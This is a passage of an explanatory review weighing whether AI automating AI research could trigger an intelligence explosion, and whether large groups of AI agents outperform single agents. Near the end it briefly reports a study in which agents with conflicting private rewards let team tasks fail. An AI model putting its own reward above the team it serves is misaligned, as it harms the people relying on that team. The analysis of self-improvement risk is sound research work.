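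|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

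Most central values are slightly above 1, and only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models excludes 1. This evidence contradicts the claim that diminishing returns obviously prevent an explosion, but it is too weak to show that one would happen.

A problem with all the estimates is that they come from a period when people did the research and companies were buying chips as well as hiring. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, dividing all of it by the growth in staff overstates researchers' productivity. Many estimates also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model.

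Tadepalli's estimate relies mainly on the cost of use. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07.

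Tadepalli also disputes the assumption in Jones's model that enough poor researchers can substitute for an excellent one. The model implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the amount of work AI can do from the range of research tasks it can do. If AI became cheaper but some tasks still needed people, those tasks would delay everything else. If AI could do more tasks but became no cheaper to run, a fixed number of chips would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. Progress accelerates only if cost and range both improve quickly enough.

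No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the range that AI can do from METR's time horizon. He assumes an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and he uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to represent research. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. His central estimate of the return on this side is 3.45, well above the threshold of one.

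Cost is therefore the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them, as mentioned earlier. He warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an explosion. When he sorted the simulations by how fast AI became cheaper, the share with an explosion rose from zero in the slowest fifth to 85 per cent in the fastest. Existing estimates of that speed differ tenfold, so better data on it would do more to settle the question than better data on everything else in his model. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that AI never takes over research completely.

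### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful each improvement in AI would have to be for progress to accelerate with fixed hardware and human labour. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from more efficient software

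The return to research is estimated at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of software efficiency on capability is set at 6.5, so making software 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 ECI points.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. For progress to keep its pace, that rise must increase research effort by 1 per cent, so each full point must increase it by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15.4). If a point increases it by more than that, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

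Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model had no effect on engineers' productivity. For recent models, they use an Anthropic survey in which staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

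This conclusion is fragile because each input is uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and how much of the development process the estimate covers. The figure for research effort comes from growth in staff and chips, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The 6.5 figure comes from the relationship between computing power and ECI across models. Using it for software requires assuming that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as extra hardware does.

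The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Staff estimated it themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research needs more than people's work. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have contributed more per point than earlier ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

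| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

Two of these changes would reverse the conclusion, as would a return of about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. The calibration is therefore most useful for identifying what companies should measure, and is not strong evidence that acceleration is still far off.

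### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 to train the final versions of its products. Experiments used most of the rest. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips did not, many of the new researchers might be unable to run experiments.

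Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how heavily research depends on it. By a rough calculation, doubling labour alone would then raise research effort by about 26 per cent, and the return to research would have to exceed three, instead of one, for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates of λ/β is that high, though three of the ranges extend that far.

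Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments that reach a given level of ability. Both inputs to research would double, and a return above one would again be enough to sustain acceleration. This depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from experiments that use little compute, and it fails if they can only learn whether an idea works by testing it in a model as large as the ones they intend to release.

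The outcome also depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. An AI might choose its experiments more carefully, stop the bad ones early, or find errors before running anything. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and experiments are equally important at first. At an elasticity of 1, a hundred times as much labour with the same number of chips produces ten times as much research, and adding labour can raise output without limit. At 0.5, even unlimited labour can no more than double the output.

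In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies changed their use of staff and experimental computing when the relative price of the two changed. Their estimates range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, so the question remains open. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

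Training compute could be another bottleneck. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the size of the model contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving about 2.6 for changes that help models of every size. If AI researchers had a fixed amount of training compute, they might not be able to repeat much of this gain, because it depended on models getting larger.

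Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Beyond that limit, further algorithmic progress does not help until the company buys more chips. But companies may have discovered methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that do not need more of them. Gundlach's history covers a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so it may not show what researchers could find if that growth stopped.

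AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. It is likely to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and least where it takes a long training run to discover whether a new design is better. But a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while, then slow when the easily checked parts had little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it fits Thorstad's expectation that any acceleration would be brief.

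### Feedback through money and other companies

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of chips, but income from better AI can buy more. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Their condition for accelerating growth includes every route by which one improvement can lead to others. Better software can speed up research directly. It can also raise income, which pays for chips that can train better models or run more experiments. Growth accelerates if the routes together return more than the original improvement, even if none would do so alone.

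In the version Cunningham and colleagues derive for AI, the contributions add up. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.6 of a further improvement through software, 0.3 through training chips and data bought with the extra income, and 0.2 through chips for running research. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates, although software alone would not have been enough to sustain it. This loop can operate inside one company before AI has much effect on the economy, because the company only needs higher revenue or investors who expect it.

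Money makes acceleration more likely but also slower, because new chips require factories, and data centres require electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI research could also become so expensive that the economy cannot pay for the next increase until productivity has grown enough to support it.

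In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a threshold closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues found. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. The effects of a small improvement grow from one round of development to the next if the number is above one, and fade if it is below one.

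An industry can pass this threshold even if none of its members does. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 when they work alone, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, departing staff or shared tools. Their combined number is 1.1. Hanson expected such leaks to keep competitors close together, and Burtsev's model shows that they could also make the whole group accelerate. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen while power stays divided, as Hanson's view requires. A government that checked each company separately might conclude that none was close to the threshold when the industry as a whole had passed it.

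Burtsev's model also shows why fast progress is poor evidence that an explosion has begun. A company can advance quickly by hiring people and buying chips while its reproduction number stays below one, and a company that has passed that threshold can at first look like one that is merely making good progress. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure both how capable each generation of AI is and how much it contributes to the next.

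### The length of each round

In the equation for AI labour, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, so efficiency becomes infinite by then. Ord attributes this result to the mathematics, which treats improvement as continuous and lets each tiny gain speed up the next immediately. In reality, a company has to develop and train a better system before it can use it.

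Ord divides progress into rounds and lets the length of a round, called the generation time, vary. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if it grows without limit over an endless series of rounds and the generation time shrinks so fast that all of those rounds fit into a finite period.

If each round of improvement takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of computing speed, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same fixed amount. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, they still become arbitrarily short, but 1,000 of them take about seven and a half years and a million take more than 14. Their total length grows without limit, so capability remains finite at every date, no matter how much each round adds. The same is true if rounds have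 a minimum length, even one second.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent. After a year of this pattern, the system would have grown about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a constant 10 per cent a month. Growth that fast would still worry most governments. Ord concludes that researchers who infer a coming singularity from rising growth rates are mistaken, because growth can stay finite while its rate rises.

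Generation times differ enormously between the routes to better AI. According to Ord, inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, so it would probably soon run out of worthwhile changes.

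A long development cycle limits acceleration even when the returns from each cycle are high. In Burtsev's model, once research is very fast, the effect of an extra improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. If a cycle takes one month, it can grow about 130-fold. Adding researchers cannot raise this maximum unless they also shorten the cycle or increase how much each improvement helps the next.

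Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months, but they think AI researchers could find ways around this, such as making each training run faster. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially the main stages of training. A fall from six months to one would be an important warning even if the improvement per round had not changed.

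### What laboratories report and researchers expect

AI companies publish more about how much research their systems do than about whether that research has rising or falling returns. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but doubling the lines of code does not necessarily double progress. The same report compares Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. This comparison is more informative than the count of lines, because choosing good experiments is one way to make progress despite a shortage of chips.

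Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). The company divided its model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic released only overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratings. He would have needed those ratings and the task list to replace his indirect estimate of how much research AI can do.

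OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company probably would not have moved scarce chips to this use unless it expected a benefit. But the starting share may have been tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

In tests on research problems, the best models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they still fail most complex debugging problems, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Together, these measures support the claim that AI is taking over a growing part of AI research, but none of them shows how much faster the next generation of models arrives as a result. A company could automate a quarter of its research and see little acceleration if people, experiments or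 training runs held up the rest.

Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback will become. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

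Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in recognising good ideas rather than producing them. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. If this limitation persists, many copies of an AI could produce many proposals and still depend on a few people to choose among them.

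Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants from the companies said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. The disagreement is hard to interpret because company researchers know more about recent systems but also have stronger reasons to be optimistic about them.

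The interviews cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. The researchers also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which does not require the growth rate to keep rising. A participant could have accepted an explosion in that sense while expecting growth to settle at a fast but constant rate.

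In a small METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

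Clark's number is higher partly because he answered a different question. An AI could build its successor alone and still take almost as long as people do now, if experiments and training runs took up most of the time or if each generation were harder to improve than the last. The METR forecasters also made their predictions nine months earlier, before most of the laboratory measurements described here.

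## Whether a group's capability outgrows its size

Unlike the argument for an intelligence explosion, the argument from cooperation depends on a gain from working as a group. Researchers have run groups of two to about 10,000 AI agents, but few of their experiments can separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of using more agents.

### The baseline of independent tries

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem. If 100 copies each try it independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one copy succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. The copies don't communicate, and on average they produce one solution between them, which is 100 times what one copy produces alone. So if a team of 100 agents succeeds 63 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for a single agent, that difference is not evidence that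 cooperation helped.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the model always solved the same one problem in 100 and never solved the others, its average would still be 1 per cent, but 100 copies would solve no more problems than one. Real models fall between these two cases. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of several models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by having three copies make the same judgement about a teammate. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, which would alone make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as independence predicts. For Claude Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as this difference in difficulty could explain. Researchers therefore need to run the separate tries, because a calculation that assumes independence will overstate how well the copies do.

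Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a set of tests, but hard when it is a business plan. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one model shared their findings through a common hub. The quality of each copy's work stopped improving at about five agents, but the group's best answer kept improving as more were added. Beyond five, the benefit of adding agents looks much like that of making extra tries. The copies also produced the right answer more often than the system selected it.

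A team of 100 agents uses roughly 100 times as much computing power as one agent. A single agent given 100 times as long to think might do just as well, so a fair test gives both sides the same total compute. But a single agent can use a large amount of compute inefficiently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions on an Elo scale, on which making ten times as many independent tries adds exactly 400 points. An agent that keeps working on one attempt improves faster than that at first, but eventually improves no faster than it would by making separate tries. Past that point, a team might beat a single agent merely because its members made several fresh starts.

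To detect a gain from working together, researchers need to compare a team both with a single agent that uses the same total compute and with the same number of agents working separately.

### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six kinds of task were web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, direct communication between members, or both.

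The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose agents talked directly to each other scored 9.2 per cent higher. On game planning, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Each step of a plan depends on the steps before it, so the agents could do little work at the same time, and splitting a fixed budget left each agent with less to use for reasoning.

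By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, because an agent's mistakes could reach the final answer unchecked. When a coordinator checked the work first, errors multiplied 4.4-fold.

Teams helped less as the single agent got better. Once one agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding others tended to lower the score, because coordination still took work and there was less room to improve. This is a problem for the argument from cooperation, since it suggests that better models would benefit less from working together. But developers can give better models harder tasks, where teams may still help. The 45 per cent figure is also only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results when Kim and colleagues tested it on held-back data.

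Coordination doesn't always prevent the mistakes it is meant to catch. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. It found no detectable difference in how often they made a change when they should have made none. Teams more often failed by running out of steps or taking no action, though other kinds of failure were rarer. On the airline tasks, teams succeeded less often than single agents.

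### Agents that repeat one another

In the early twentieth century, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss in groups of AI agents. Their subject is redundancy rather than effort. They estimate how many independent agents would provide as much information as a group whose answers tend to agree:

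effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

N is the number of agents, and the correlation runs from zero, when their answers are independent, to one, when they always agree. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 agents are equivalent to about 7.7 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 9.9. The limit is ten, however large the group gets, unless the correlation falls as agents join. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

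Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 copies on difficult exam questions. In the main experiment, the copies answered separately, read one another's answers, and revised their own twice. Thirty copies debating this way had an effective size of about 1.2 on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When each copy saw only its own earlier answer, the effective size on the arithmetic problems rose to about six, so reading other copies' answers made the group less varied.

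Debate still improved accuracy, but probably not because the agents learned from one another. In one control, agents that read answers to unrelated questions before revising improved on the arithmetic problems about as much as agents that reread their own work. Rereading raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within three points of the same result. Most of the benefit seems to come from having another chance to answer. Mixing different models raised the limit on effective size, but changing how many agents talked, or for how long, did not.

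These results apply to a narrow kind of group. The measure counts all agreement as redundancy, so 30 agents that all gave the correct answer would have an effective size of about one. Most of the models were small. Every agent also answered the whole question, whereas an engineering team gains mainly because its members do different parts of the job.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that adding agents to a group can also make it perform worse. They ran one to eight copies of a model in a shared conversation. Each agent read everything so far and added a message, and after three rounds the first agent wrote the final answer. Groups of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as agents were added. With models about ten times larger, performance generally improved at first and then declined.

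The amount of reading grew much faster than the group. If agents read every earlier message before writing a new one, two agents writing six messages over three rounds do 15 readings, while eight agents writing 24 messages do 276. Four times as many agents therefore do about 18 times as much reading, which is why the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) grew with the square of the group's size.

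Long conversations can confuse a language model, so Li and colleagues padded the shorter ones with filler to make them all the same length. Scores still rose and then fell as agents were added. On abstract algebra, one of the larger models scored 60.8 per cent with two agents, 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. Another model scored 27 points lower on logical reasoning with eight agents than with one, a drop that is harder to dismiss as chance.

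The larger groups did worse despite having more agents and more computing power, which shows that a badly organised group can get worse as it grows. Four agents may not be the best number for other work, since few organisations make every member read every message.

### Hundreds and thousands of agents

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bottleneck by having no central coordinator. Each agent reads the group's recent progress, claims a piece of work, does it, tests it, and merges the result into a shared copy of the program. Agents also record facts and failed approaches in a searchable log and settle overlapping claims to work by direct message.

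The researchers asked groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours, without the internet. The programs were the five hardest of ProgramBench's 200 tasks. On average, the rebuilt programs passed 19.3 per cent of their tests with one agent, 20.7 per cent with eight, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 per cent with 128 and 55.1 per cent with 1,024.

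Crawley and Tanaka describe this rise as logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the group adds about the same number of points. That is roughly right, though the gains shrank. On pandoc, doublings up to 128 agents added an average of 2.4 points each, and later doublings added 1.4. The smaller gains don't prove that larger groups cooperated less well, because the remaining tests may have been harder.

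A better comparison is how much work each group needed to reach the same score. Zhan and colleagues report when each group first passed 30 per cent of the pandoc tests. Multiplying that time by the number of agents gives the total agent time.

| Agents | Time to pass 30 per cent of the tests | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 2 and 6 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| 8 | 90 minutes | 12 hours |
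| 32 | 60 minutes | 32 hours |
| 128 | 30 minutes | 64 hours |

The times come from periodic checks, so a group may have reached 30 per cent somewhat earlier than recorded. Even so, the largest of these groups finished at least four times as fast as the single agent and probably used at least ten times as much agent time. A group gain would have required 128 agents to finish more than 128 times as fast. Zhan and colleagues fixed the clock time and let total compute grow with the group, which is the right test for someone who needs a result quickly but cannot show a group gain.

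Zhan and colleagues' agents did become better organised as the groups grew. At 128 agents, they began choosing reviewers with relevant experience and agreed on a standard procedure for merging work. At 1,024, several specialised in integrating other agents' code. The agents organised themselves this way without instructions to take particular roles. Their organisation probably helped the group keep improving, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure by how much.

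Other large groups gained nothing from their size. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) increased the number of agents from 64 to 256, and their average quality score stayed at about 0.96. At 256, roughly 45 per cent of the agents chose to do nothing. With scores already that high, the extra agents may have had no useful work to do.

A much larger group worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. A correct answer could earn a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a system of AI agents had proved that such a breakdown can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

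The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need about 82 years to write that much.

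No single agent could have done the same amount of work in the same time. But OpenAI mentions no attempt by 10,000 agents working separately, or by 100 groups of 100, so it is impossible to tell how much the agents gained from communicating or whether a smaller group would have been enough.

Human researchers also helped. They gave groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups, including the one that succeeded. Partway through, they switched to a more capable version of the model. They also gave the agents a solution to a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours. The two problems differ too much for comparing them to show what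 the extra agents contributed.

OpenAI published a graph in which the success rate on a set of open mathematical problems rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Crawley and Tanaka point out that the company does not say whether the extra power was used to run more agents or to let each one think longer. The graph supports the claim that computing power helps, but it cannot show the effect of group size.

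The proof was still being examined months later. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed it was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. OpenAI had also produced a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean version does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal.

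Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. If they reached it with far fewer agents, that would suggest a group of 10,000 was unnecessary, though they could also have benefited from earlier work.

### Brooks's law and human teams

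Managers of large software projects met similar problems long before AI agents existed. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New members need training, which takes time from those who already know the work. Some tasks have to happen in order, however many people are available. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk also grows much faster than the team. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100.

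For 10,000 agents, the formula gives almost 50 million pairs. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, so if each message had one recipient, at most about 5 per cent of the pairs could have communicated. Large groups work only if most members usually ignore most of the others. Human organisations do this with managers and departments, and the agents in *Agensh* did it with a shared log and a shared copy of the program.

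Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in groups of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Tokens per agent measure neither the quality of the application nor the time taken to build it, so this low point is weak evidence for an optimal group size, although it has been read as showing one. Agents that share a small job may each use few tokens because each has little to do.

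Brooks's remedy was a "surgical team", in which one expert does the central work and the others support them. Wu and colleagues built a version for AI agents, with a coordinator and specialists. It produced applications comparable in quality to other systems' and used about as many tokens, but it took longer.

In another experiment, agents developed a similar structure through training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to play every role in a small company, including a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. The agents had a deadline and were all rewarded equally for the group's result. In software projects, the share of new hires with "lead" roles rose during training from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. These leads did about twice as much of the building as other specialists and spent far less of their effort on coordination. Other specialists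 read a lead's work 15 times as often as they read one another's.

The structure also limited communication. Each specialist gained about one contact for every three teammates added, whereas it would have gained three if everybody had talked to everybody. The number of contacts still grew with the team, but more slowly than Brooks's formula predicts.

AI groups escape some of the limits on human teams. Copying an agent avoids most of the training that Brooks worried about. In *Avalon-M1*, agents could read a full record of any teammate's work, while people have to rely on what their colleagues remember to report. But agents still have to wait for one another when a task's steps must happen in order, and reading takes computing power even when it takes little time. They are also more likely to make the same errors than a varied group of people would be.

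Human groups also differ in how well they cooperate. The psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported in 2010 that groups which do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. They called this a collective intelligence factor, and it was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took more equal turns in conversation. If the same holds for AI, developers could improve a group without improving its members. However, Woolley and her colleagues did not show that people achieve more in a group than they would working separately, because they only compared groups with one another.

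Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to cooperate. Zarov and colleagues put a model trained in their system and two that were not into the same company structure. The trained model did better as a group than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, while each untrained model did worse as a group on 12 of 16. The untrained models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork, but an experiment that finds no benefit from a group may be testing agents that never learned to work in one.

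Cooperation also breaks down easily when members have reasons to put themselves first. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams in which each agent had a reward that conflicted with the team's, and a team succeeded only if every member did. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 78 per cent of the time with two agents and never with six or more.

### A test with both controls

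Zarov and colleagues also ran the two comparisons that a fair test needs. In the first, they gave one agent as many output tokens as the whole company used, and refused to accept its answer until it had used them. In the second, they ran eight agents that never communicated and had another copy of the model choose the best answer. The table gives percentage scores on six of the 14 tests for which they ran both comparisons.

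| Test | One agent | One agent with the company's tokens | Eight separate agents | Company with up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
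| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

The company's large lead over one agent in professional work, research, proofs and finding facts (first and last columns) mostly disappears when the company is compared with the controls. On the 11 tests where the company beat a single agent, giving the single agent more tokens recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Averaged over all 14 tests, the company was less than one point ahead of eight separate agents.

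Separate agents did best at finding obscure facts, probably because one lucky search was enough and the selector could recognise the answer. The company did worst on both kinds of programming task in the table. This seems to conflict with the *Agensh* results, but the tasks in *Agensh* involved building an entire large program, which can be split into more independent pieces than repairing one fault can.

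Professional work is the best candidate for a true group gain. The company scored four points more than one agent with the same number of tokens and almost 12 points more than eight separate agents. Its score rose with the number of hires, from 30.3 per cent with two to 34.2 per cent with four and 37.0 per cent with eight. Different agents can do parts of these tasks at the same time, though somebody has to combine the parts into one result, and eight separate agents that each attempt the whole job get no benefit from dividing it.

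The company also beat both controls on four other tests, but by margins of 0.2 to 3.3 points, which could easily be chance. On mathematical proofs, a company with four hires scored 45.2 per cent, more than six points above either control, but the score fell to 39.0 per cent with eight hires. Picking the best size after seeing the scores makes the group look better than it would to someone who had to choose in advance.

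Even the result for professional work needs some caution. Zarov and colleagues tested a model they had built and trained to work in a company, which may have put it at a disadvantage when it worked alone. The gain was also modest. Nine agents, including the chief executive, raised the score from 21.4 to 37.0 per cent, and more thinking by one agent would have produced most of that rise.

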